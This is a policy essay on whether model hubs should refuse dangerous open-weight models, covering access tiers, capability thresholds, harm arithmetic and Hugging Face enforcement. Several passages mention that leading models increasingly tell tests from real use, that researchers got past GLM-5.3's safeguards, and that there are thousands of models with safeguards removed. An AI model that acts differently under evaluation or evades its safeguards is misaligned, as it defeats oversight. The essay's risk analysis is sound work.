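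Access still varies a lot between tiers. On a benchmark of 50 cyber tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for users in the lowest tier. They blocked none in the middle tier, where the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. These figures don't show whether the safeguards would have blocked Hugging Face's logs in the lowest tier, but they suggest that a vetted defender can still be refused often.

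According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply for the lowest tier. That reduces the risk that vetting serves only large firms. But the developer still chooses who gets access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry. A defender whom Anthropic and OpenAI both reject, or who applies during an attack, may have only open-weight models to use.

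### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best test so far of giving defenders a closed model first. About 50 organisations that maintain important software got Claude Mythos Preview first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

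The head start was real, but fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic also searched free software that volunteers maintain. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The backlog then grew. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all kinds and knew of 97 fixes, according to a post on the site of the security project Openwall (2026). Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes. The share with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled to about 4,500. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it.

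Critics doubt that the effort was as valuable as the totals suggest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. The maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. VulnCheck sells competing information about flaws, but its complaint about curl is easy to check. It is harder to tell why attackers used so few of the flaws. The flaws may never have been very useful to them, or defenders may have fixed the useful ones in time.

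Anthropic's own figure for Glasswing as a whole is much larger, at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News. Most of those are in the partners' software, which paid staff can repair. Volunteers have received less help, and they are the defenders restricted access is most likely to leave behind.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so the first 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of them. The company also expected many rivals to have similar models within six to 12 months. In less than three months, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

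Commey's model includes a head start like this one. It protects a defender only if the defender finishes deploying the protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders deploy at a rate $\mu$ and the head start lasts $\tau$ years, the chance of success is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the adversaries' rate. The fraction is the chance that the defender beats the adversary in a race with no deadline, and the bracket is the chance that one of them finishes before the deadline. With Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, a head start of five months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, succeeds 55% of the time. Slow defenders do far worse. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 4, a full year gives them an 11% chance, and extending it for ever would hardly help because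 the adversaries nearly always win the race.

A hub that delays a model is trying to lengthen $\tau$. One hub acting alone barely lengthens it, because the model becomes public the day any other site hosts it.

### Does the defence keep up?

Even a quick fix can help attackers for a while because of the patch gap, which Epoch AI's researchers exploited in Firefox. They succeeded months after Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview, even though Mozilla is a fast and well-funded defender. A company that installs updates once a quarter gives attackers much more time.

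Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender must guard against all of them, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term. But defenders can search their code before releasing it, and one good fix protects everyone who installs it. Over several years, these advantages could outweigh the attackers' if new code contains few flaws and defenders repair old code faster than attackers can exploit it.

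Wider access to models helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but it does less to speed up repairs, which depend on people with time to check them. There may be ways to help small defenders without giving anyone the model. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's scanning product now runs the closed model Mythos 5 on code that a customer owns and returns only the findings and suggested fixes. The more volunteers can use such services, the less defenders lose when a hub refuses a model, though for now open weights are the only option that doesn't require anyone's permission.

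### Is there a patch for biology?

The argument that open weights help defenders is much weaker in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. The serious software flaws that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to fix. The fastest vaccine response so far was to Covid-19. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, by which time governments had reported about 1.5 million deaths. Most of the world waited longer for doses.

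Defenders can also do less in advance against a new pathogen than against a software flaw. The flaw is already in the code, so they can find it before an attacker does, but the pathogen may not exist until someone makes it. Governments can stockpile vaccines against known threats such as smallpox, but even with a head start with an AI model, they wouldn't know which unknown pathogen to prepare for.

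Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the closest counterpart to a patch. When a supplier improves its screening software, all of its customers are covered at once, although an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Cleaner indoor air and better sewage monitoring for new diseases would help against many pathogens, including unknown ones, but these measures take years of building and spending, and a volunteer with a downloaded model probably wouldn't speed them up much. Researchers who design vaccines and drugs do benefit from capable models, but they mostly work in institutions that a closed developer could vet.

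In Commey's terms, adding defenders brings a lower return in biology than in cyber, and the irreversible loss is larger. Both differences favour keeping a dangerous model under control, so the case for a developer to withhold one is stronger in biology.

A single hub's refusal may prevent more attacks in cyber than in biology, although a cyberattack usually does less harm and one successful biological attack could be a catastrophe. Someone prepared to spend months in a laboratory is unlikely to give up because a download page is missing, and the impulsive people whom a refusal does stop would probably have failed in the laboratory anyway. A careless hacker can do damage in an afternoon, so stopping one is more likely to prevent an attack.

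## At what capability level would the line fall?

To refuse models for being too capable, a hub needs a definition of "too capable" that a tester can check. The definition could depend on what a model can do, how much it helps people, how it compares with models they already have, or what harm it has caused. Whether today's open-weight models count as too capable depends on which of these four kinds of threshold is used.

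### Four kinds of threshold

A model crosses an ability threshold by completing a specified task. For cyberattacks, the task could be "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 has already completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. For biology, the task could be to outscore experts on SecureBio's virology questions, which Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Beam all do.

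Thresholds like these are easy to check, but they go out of date. Anterola and colleagues report that top models now solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, so it no longer separates strong models from very strong ones. Small, cheap models will probably complete most fixed tasks eventually, and a hub that kept the old threshold would refuse models that add no harm. Results also depend on how hard the testers try. On "The Last Ones", raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

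An uplift threshold depends on what people achieve with the model. A hub might, for instance, refuse any model that makes novices twice as likely to succeed at laboratory work. No open-weight model clearly triggers that rule today, mostly because nobody seems to have run a suitable trial of one. Even a good trial can be inconclusive. Active Site's trial of closed models could not rule out either a small reduction or more than a doubling in success on a typical laboratory task. That result would trigger the rule if the developer had to prove that the model less than doubles success, but not if critics had to prove that it more than doubles it. The trial also took eight weeks of laboratory work, while a hub may have only days to decide about a new model.

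A relative threshold compares a new model with existing ones. A rule against any model that is better at hacking than all earlier open-weight models would have stopped GLM-5.3 in August, and would stop each new leader after it, however small the improvement. A rule against models that surpass the best closed ones would have allowed GLM-5.3. OpenAI released gpt-oss on the grounds that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticises that decision because the standard is a moving target. Comparison with closed models also makes an open-weight model look more acceptable when a closed developer releases something stronger, even though attackers who can't get past the closed model's safeguards have gained nothing.

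The last option is to wait for observed harm. The UK's report in November of attackers using cheap open-weight models might trigger such a rule for cyberattacks, though a hub would still have to work out which models the attackers had used. Nothing comparable has happened in biology. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. If a model created a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90% chance of ten years without one. Waiting makes more sense for frequent, smaller harms such as ransomware, because a hub can learn from one model before it decides about the next.

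A hub could combine these thresholds. It could use a quick ability test to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, then decide what to do with them based on a slower assessment of uplift and alternatives.

### The thresholds companies already use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published capability levels at which they add protections to their own models. Their levels for biological and cyber risk, paraphrased, are as follows.

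| Company and level | Biological risk | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without a person | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
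| Anthropic, lower | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, upper | Lets a well-funded team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists | None |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

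OpenAI's levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, but OpenAI was still applying the Critical level in September. Anthropic's levels come from the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google DeepMind's wording is from September 2025, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues. The company issued a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. According to an updated post by Google DeepMind (2025), the new version adds another kind of level, "tracked capability levels", in some domains.

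The companies use a mix of the first two kinds of threshold. OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do, regardless of who else can already do it, while Google DeepMind's depend on added harm. The lower biological levels are similar because all three concern help for non-experts.

Thresholds defined in words leave a lot open to interpretation. In April 2026, Anthropic's upper biological threshold covered models that "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic accepted that many models already met this wording if read literally, but argued that this reading did not match the danger it had in mind. By July, Anthropic had rewritten the threshold to require that a model replace scarce expertise. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company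 is clarifying its threshold or raising it because its models have reached it.

### A common floor for cyber, but not for biology

Anterola and colleagues want to replace this patchwork with common minimum thresholds, or "floors", that outsiders could check. A company could still set stricter ones. Their method starts from expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year, $N$, by the chance that an attempt succeeds, $P$, and the average harm from a success, $h$:

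$$E[H] = N \times P \times h.$$

The harm AI adds is the difference between this total with AI and without it. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the researchers assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and do $4 million of damage each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview leads to 5,000 more attempts, of which 60% succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

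The added harm across ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through an online service. The researchers adjust this figure for other ways of releasing the same model.

| How people get the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Service open to the public | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
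| Service for vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion |

The researchers stress that these figures illustrate a method and are not forecasts. The figure for open weights is twice the figure for a public service because they assumed that ratio. The 60% success rate comes from Mythos Preview's results on "The Last Ones", which has no defenders. Elsewhere in the paper, multiplying the success rates for each stage of a ransomware attack gives an overall rate of 8.4%. Using that rate instead would cut the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The calculation also leaves out any help that the model gives defenders.

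The researchers put their cyber floor where they did because no model released before 2026 had ever completed the whole network in "The Last Ones", so the first completions marked a real change in ability. The dollar figures don't explain the choice, either. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the network would still add about $49.9 billion a year, mostly through phishing and other simple attacks. That is about 50 times the $1 billion reference point they take from California's AI safety law.

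A model crosses the floor if the confidence interval for its completion rate on "The Last Ones" lies entirely above zero, given 100 million tokens per attempt and a number of attempts fixed in advance. A single success is always enough. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%. A model's chance of crossing therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the floor in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

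The paper is dated 20 July, and three days later the British and American institutes published Kimi K3's single success. If the institutes used the same token budget, an open-weight model has been above the proposed floor since then. But the floor is meant to trigger stronger safeguards, and Anterola and colleagues say it should not decide releases by itself. They suggest higher levels for models that find flaws unaided or break into well-defended targets.

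For biology, they conclude that nobody can set a floor yet. No single existing test covers the whole path to an attack, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has been validated by more than one company. There are also too few real attacks to check any estimate against. To set a floor, they say, experts would need to estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulations. A model might cross the floor if it at least doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of those simulations, meaning in about one in ten of them.

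The help would also have to come at the stages that stop most people now, such as obtaining materials, rather than at the information stage. The researchers warn against treating each stage as a single obstacle, because there may be several ways past it. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, someone who can try all three has about a 27% chance of getting through.

### Why a threshold for safeguards isn't a threshold for refusal

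The companies chose these levels, such as OpenAI's High, to decide when to add protections. A hub that used one of them to decide which open-weight models to refuse would be making a decision with quite different consequences.

OpenAI released Astra, a closed model, even though it had reached Critical, the highest cyber threshold that any of the three companies has published. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release, and Astra is now a public product.

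Companies can add safeguards on weak evidence because most customers can still use the model. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met that level. Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold, but its general models still block most cyber work, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains. If Anthropic is being too cautious, a defender can apply for vetted access. If a hub refuses to host a model out of the same caution, the defender has to find it elsewhere, as does everyone who wanted it for work unrelated to security.

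On the other hand, safeguards on open-weight models don't last, so the same ability is more dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model reaches the lower biological threshold be able to argue strongly that the model won't make small groups much more likely to cause a catastrophe, even if they steal the weights. A developer that publishes the weights can hardly make that argument, since anyone can download them. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from a standard that open-weight developers can't meet, but the reasoning seems sound if the model has crossed the threshold.

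Open-weight models lack lasting safeguards, which is a reason to set the line lower for them than for closed models. But a hub's refusal to host a model has drawbacks and is easy to get around, and these are reasons to set the line higher. Which matters more depends on the size of the harm and how many people a refusal would stop.

### Thresholds written for open weights

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, address the first of these reasons in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also want testers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do by fine-tuning it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

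The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green.** The risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions whose safeguards someone has removed. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow.** The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by hosting platforms. The developer might give vetted researchers access first, or offer the model as a service while it evaluates the weights.
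- **Red.** The developer suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong here, only society's wider defences are left.

The zone depends partly on how well society can absorb the harm. A model that is red this year could be yellow in three years if companies have repaired their software or suppliers of synthetic DNA have improved their screening. This is an advantage over a fixed task, because the line can move up as defenses improve.

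The amount of scrutiny depends separately on how a release compares with the best closed models. Releases that surpass them get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Those that match them get standard tests, and those well below get lighter treatment. The framework doesn't specify how far behind counts as "well below". GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index but close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, so a developer could argue for either standard tests or lighter treatment.

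This scale also moves whenever closed models improve. An open-weight model with Mythos Preview's abilities would have called for strict testing in April 2026 but might call for much less a year later, even though it could attack the same targets just as well. A company that usually releases models slightly behind the leaders, as Z.ai does, could benefit from this scale. The framework does warn that small increases in risk add up, and it recommends that developers periodically review the threshold. Z.ai was also more careful with GLM-5.3 than a light-touch rule would require. It gave vetted security partners access first, then opened the model more widely as a service, and published the weights last.

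Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access for people as well as zones for models. Most open-weight models would stay fully open. If a leading model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, just as researchers must apply to use the UK Biobank's medical data. Other people could experiment with a model in a "sandbox" without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers. They leave the choice of thresholds to government AI institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

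Tiers let a hub be cautious while some honest users keep their access. But verified downloads work only if every recipient keeps the files private, which did not happen with Meta's first LLaMA model. The sandbox is safer because users never receive the files, though this makes it a form of closed access.

### A break-even rule

These proposals help to identify dangerous models, but they don't show whether refusing to host one would do any good. A simple calculation, in which all the numbers are invented, can illustrate how the considerations fit together.

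Suppose that a model's release adds harm $H$ and benefit $B$, measured in the same units. If the hub hosts the model, the net result is $B - H$. If it refuses, it prevents a share $k$ of the harm and a share $j$ of the benefit, because some attackers and some honest users go without. It also pays a cost $G$ for gatekeeping, which covers testing, appeals and mistakes. The net result is then $(1-j)B - (1-k)H - G$. Refusal pays when this is greater than $B - H$, which simplifies to

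$$kH > jB + G.$$

The left side is the harm that refusal prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes. Suppose $H$ is 400, $B$ is 500, $j$ is 0.1 and $G$ is 10, so the loss is 50 + 10, or 60. Refusal is then worth doing if it prevents a fifth of the harm, which is 80, but not if it prevents only a twentieth, which is 20.

In this example, the model does more good than harm, but refusing to host it can still be worthwhile because refusal prevents a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If $H$ were 1,000, the model would do twice as much harm as good, but a refusal that prevented a twentieth of the harm would prevent only 50 in harm and lose 60 in benefit. Whether the model is good for the world and whether this hub should refuse it are therefore different questions. A developer who hasn't yet released the weights faces a different calculation because withholding them makes both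 $k$ and $j$ much larger.

A small chance of a very large harm can change the answer. $H$ is an expected value, so each possible harm is weighted by its probability. If the model also creates a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe with a harm of 1,000,000, $H$ rises from 400 to 1,400.

| Case | Harm prevented | Cost of refusal | Does refusal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal prevents 20% of ordinary harm | 80 | 60 | Yes |
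| Refusal prevents 5% of ordinary harm | 20 | 60 | No |
| 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and refusal prevents 5% of all harm | 70 | 60 | Yes |
| The same chance, but refusal prevents 5% of ordinary harm and 1% of the catastrophic risk | 30 | 60 | No |

In the third case, the decision would reverse if the chance of catastrophe were below 0.08%. No existing test could distinguish 0.08% from 0.1%, or probably even from 0.01%. People who accept the same evidence can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they make different guesses about the probability of a very rare event.

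The fourth case shows why it is risky to multiply a huge harm by an optimistic $k$. The people most likely to cause a catastrophe may also be the most willing to look for the files elsewhere. If so, the possibility of catastrophe raises $H$ but lowers the share of it that a refusal prevents.

The rule also requires a common unit for harms and benefits, which is harder to find than it seems. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, partly to avoid putting a price on a life. A hub that weighs a possible epidemic against programmers' convenience has to set such a price, at least implicitly.

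### GLM-5.3 and a model with proven biological uplift

For a model like GLM-5.3, the added harm and the benefit are probably both large, since attackers and defenders can use the same hacking skills and many other people use such models for ordinary programming. One hub could prevent only a small share of the harm, because Z.ai has an interest in distributing the model and its licence lets anyone else do so. If a single hub refused to host it, the harm prevented would therefore probably not justify the lost benefit, unless many attackers give up at the first obstacle. If Z.ai and the large hubs all withheld the model, they would stop more attackers, but also more defenders.

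A delay might work better than a permanent refusal to host. If Z.ai and the hubs held back the weights for a month while software makers fixed the flaws the model could find, honest users would lose a month of use, and some attacks would permanently stop working. The benefit depends on how quickly people install the fixes.

An open-weight model might instead be shown, in a large and well-run trial, to make people with basic training several times as likely to complete the laboratory work for a dangerous pathogen. Rare but enormous harms would then dominate $H$. Researchers would benefit somewhat from the model's biological abilities, but most of them could get those abilities through vetted access to a closed model. Defenders would gain less than in cyber, since there is no quick patch for an unknown pathogen. So the hub could be justified in refusing the model even if refusal stopped only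 a small share of the people who might misuse it. But if identical files were easy to find elsewhere, $k$ could be too close to zero for any plausible $H$ to justify refusal.

The lines for cyber and biology can therefore fall at different levels. In cyber, a hub could reasonably host a model that sometimes completes a whole attack on a weakly defended network, because the harm comes in many limited incidents that defenders can respond to. In biology, it could refuse a model that only raises a novice's chance of success from very low to low. The case for the stricter line in biology rests on the size of the possible harm, so it applies even if the model is worse at biology than at hacking.

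A general-purpose model has both sets of abilities in one file. If a hub refuses such a model because of its biological knowledge, the programmers, translators and security teams who wanted it also lose access, and their losses belong in $B$. If filtering the training data turns out to work, developers could reduce those losses by publishing a version without the dangerous biological knowledge. The hub could then host that version and refuse the other.

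## Could a hub tell which models are over the line, and what could it do about them?

A hub that wanted to host a filtered version of a model but not the unfiltered one would have to tell the two files apart. They would have the same size and format, and a person couldn't distinguish them by reading the billions of numbers inside. Size is a rough clue to ability, since very small language models rarely do well at hard tasks. But GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at building exploits, even though they share a base model. The malware scans that hubs already run don't measure ability. Someone has to run a model on tasks to find out what it can do.

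### What a serious test takes

The cheapest tests are exam questions, which a computer can ask and mark without supervision, but they mostly measure knowledge. Simulated attacks are more informative and can still be cheap to run. At the developer's prices, a full run of GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated company network cost about $46. That excludes pay for the people who built the network and who know how to get good work out of a model. Epoch AI's researchers spent over $100,000 on an experiment that tested one model on Firefox.

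Trials with people take the most time. Active Site's laboratory trial allowed for almost 24,000 hours of participants' work, and the result was still too imprecise to settle how much the models helped. A hub that wanted its own tests would also need virologists and exploit developers to write the tasks and mark the answers. Civitai has only a handful of employees and could not run such trials or develop its own tests.

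A high score shows that a model can do something, but a low score may only show that the testers couldn't get it to. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that testers who only send a model prompts and read its answers learn only the minimum it could do if misused. The model may refuse to answer, or the testers may give it too little computing power or poor tools. The framework also warns that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Testers can also miss an ability by chance, since a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

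The remedy is to test deliberately modified versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This requires full access to the weights, which a hub has for every model it hosts, so in this respect it is better placed than an outside tester of a closed model. But the hub would then hold the most dangerous versions of the models it was worried about. Judging by the July breach, Hugging Face would need much better security before keeping them.

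### Thirty models among 3 million

Suppose a hub automatically screens all 3 million of its models, 30 of which are over the line. The screen catches 95% of those 30 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which would be very good for a quick test.

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Over the line | 30 | About 28 |
| Below the line | 2,999,970 | About 30,000 |

Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 100,000 to one, so only about one in a thousand of the models the screen flags is dangerous. For half of the flagged models to be dangerous, the screen could wrongly flag at most about one in 100,000 harmless models.

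If the hub removed every flagged model, it would wrongly take down the models of about a thousand honest uploaders for each dangerous model it caught. Checking the flagged models first would be expensive. Testing every one ten times on a simulated network would cost about $14 million at GLM-5.2's price, and giving every one an investigation on the scale of Epoch AI's would cost $3 billion.

A second screen with the same accuracy would cut the false alarms to about 300 and still flag 27 of the dangerous models. A third would cut the false alarms to three and still flag 26. That works only if the screens make unrelated mistakes, and they probably don't. A harmless model that had memorised the answers to well-known hacking puzzles could do well on several hacking tests. A dangerous model that refused one tester's requests would probably refuse the next tester's too.

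New uploads would keep setting off false alarms. Hugging Face grew from just over 300,000 models in August 2023 to more than 3 million in 2026, an average of very roughly 2,500 a day. If the 30 dangerous models had arrived evenly over those three years, the screen would have raised about 25 false alarms a day and a true one every five or six weeks. After dismissing more than 900 false alarms in a row, a reviewer might well dismiss a real one by mistake.

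### Testing the parents

Fortunately, most models on a hub are related to one another. Training a leading model from scratch costs so much that only a few dozen base models could plausibly be over the line, and many of the rest are derivatives. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the base model on the model card, and many do because it helps people find their work.

A hub could therefore test the base models thoroughly and apply each result to the derivatives. Suppose there are 40 base models and three are over the line. The same screen would catch nearly all of the three, with a less than even chance of any false alarm among the other 37, so about nine alarms in ten would be correct. The alarms are more reliable than before because 7.5% of the models screened are dangerous, instead of 0.001%. Spending $100,000 on each of the 40 would cost $4 million, a small sum for a company that Nvidia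 has agreed to buy.

This works best if the testers have already tried to draw out the base model's most dangerous capabilities. Their result then covers much of what later users might do to it, so the hub doesn't have to examine each copy.

Tracing fails in several situations, though. The simplest is when an uploader leaves the parent model's name blank or gives a false one. Researchers have methods for inferring which base model a derivative comes from, and developers can put a hidden mark in the weights. According to the framework, people can defeat both with some effort. The few uploaders who want to hide a dangerous model have a reason to make that effort.

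A merged model combines the weights of several parent models. A hub could treat it as over the line if any of its parents is, but that rule would miss a dangerous model merged from harmless parents. Someone can also train a new model on a stronger model's answers. The new model contains none of the stronger model's weights, so comparing files wouldn't reveal the connection.

Small specialised models may have no well-known parent. A university group can train a biological design model from scratch, and the model's danger has little to do with its size or its scores on general tests. A hub would need a separate list of such models, and specialists to review them. But these models are fairly easy to identify, since a model built to read DNA or protein sequences normally takes a different kind of input from a chatbot.

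Further training can also make a derivative much more capable than its parent, as the jump to GLM-5.3 suggests. The framework recommends that developers test a model again after any material change to its training, its tools or how it is released. A hub can ask uploaders about such changes but can't easily check their answers. But few uploaders have Z.ai's resources, so a hub could reasonably retest only the derivatives made by large, well-funded teams and rely on the parent models' results for the rest.

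### Hugging Face's policy

Hugging Face's own rules don't require any of this testing. ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, from an archive of companies' terms, quotes the relevant part of the content policy, which prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Read very broadly, the ban on malicious code could cover any strong coding model, since such a model could write malware if asked, but Hugging Face plainly doesn't read it that way.

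ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* describes the version of the policy captured in August 2026, which is dated 10 April 2025. That version is older than gpt-oss and all of the open-weight models that governments tested for hacking this summer. None of the clauses quoted there limits a model's capabilities. The closest is a rule, which seems to be aimed at Australian users, that uploaders must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that someone could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The hub has therefore already accepted, for two kinds of harm, that its rules can cover what other people could do with a model.

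Hugging Face could also refuse a model for its abilities without changing its policy. Another clause, quoted by ConductAtlas, lets the company moderate content outside the listed categories. Developers would then be unable to know in advance where the limit was.

Hugging Face said in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that it prefers to let users and uploaders settle disputes together, with staff "intervening only when necessary". Its moderation guide describes a form for reporting a model, which offers four reasons: an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or "other". The report leads to a public discussion, which is an awkward place to share evidence that a model is good at something dangerous.

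### One removal and 6,500 models

The best public evidence about enforcement comes from Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published by the AI news site Transformer on 11 November. In July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "uncensored" or similar, meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October it took down one of these, a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, whose name didn't mention offensive use, was still up. So was a different uploader's version, which was described as built for offensive cybersecurity and came with claims that it had produced working ransomware.

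Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model marketed for attacks and not others. It had said a little more about an earlier investigation of models for making sexual deepfakes. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quotes the company's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, as saying staff are "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines". She asked people to report such content but did not answer questions about whether the company looked for it proactively.

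The 6,500 models are about 0.2% of the hub's total. The count relies on uploaders' own labels, so it misses altered models that weren't labeled as such, and it includes weak models that would be of little use to a hacker. The policy doesn't ban removing safeguards, so most of the 6,500 may well comply with it. The models that most clearly break it are the few that their makers openly promote for attacks, and staff could find those with a text search. Only one removal is known, but there may have been others, since a deleted page may attract no attention.

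Enforcement also looks weak where testing is easy. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that a European watchdog found seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when given a plain prompt. Anyone can run that test in a minute, and a hub that doesn't act on the results is unlikely to run a month of hacking tests without outside pressure.

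### Banning only the altered copies

One compromise would leave GLM-5.3 on the hub and ban the versions without safeguards. It would be easy to explain and would spare most honest users. But it wouldn't be a capability rule, because the original can do the same things. Removing safeguards makes a model more willing to help but doesn't in itself make it more skilled. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

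Altering the original model to make it more willing to help with hacking would add little, because Fasano and colleagues usually got past its safeguards anyway. A ban on altered copies might achieve somewhat more in biology, at least for models such as Beam and gpt-oss that refuse most high-risk requests.

Such a ban would slow people who can run a model but can't alter one, and that group is shrinking. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that new tools have made altering a model quick and simple, and that the number of models on Hugging Face altered by one popular method rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000. The largest models are harder to alter, but running them also takes expensive hardware and some expertise, so many of the people who can run them can also alter them. The ban would matter more to customers of hosting companies,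 some of which offer altered models from the hub to people with no hardware of their own.

Honest users would also lose out if hubs removed these models. Michigan Public quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, on how such models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Police might also use one to simulate a terrorist attack. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing safeguards, says most of the demand is for legitimate research. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can see what people do with a model on their own computers. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Weidmann is preparing to keep his tool available if hubs take these models down.

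A ban on altered copies may still be worthwhile as a small obstacle to casual misuse. Altered copies are generally no more capable than the original, although one trained on attacks may be. But if the hub decides that GLM-5.3 itself is over the line, removing only the altered copies leaves the main danger in place.

### Short of refusal

A hub that has doubts about a model can do several things besides refusing it.

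| Measure | Whom it slows | Cost to honest users | Does a hub use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for outside testing | Everyone, until the files appear elsewhere | Days or weeks without the model | No large hub seems to require it |
| Identity checks before download | Opportunists and people afraid of being traced | Privacy, and access for people without accepted documents | Only in a weak form, as gating on Hugging Face |
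| Warnings | Hardly any attackers | A click | Hugging Face, for sexual and violent content |
| No promotion | People who are only browsing | Useful models are harder to find | Hugging Face's policy allows it |
| Refusing only altered versions | People who can't alter a model themselves | Some security and police research | Hugging Face has removed at least one, apparently for its stated purpose |

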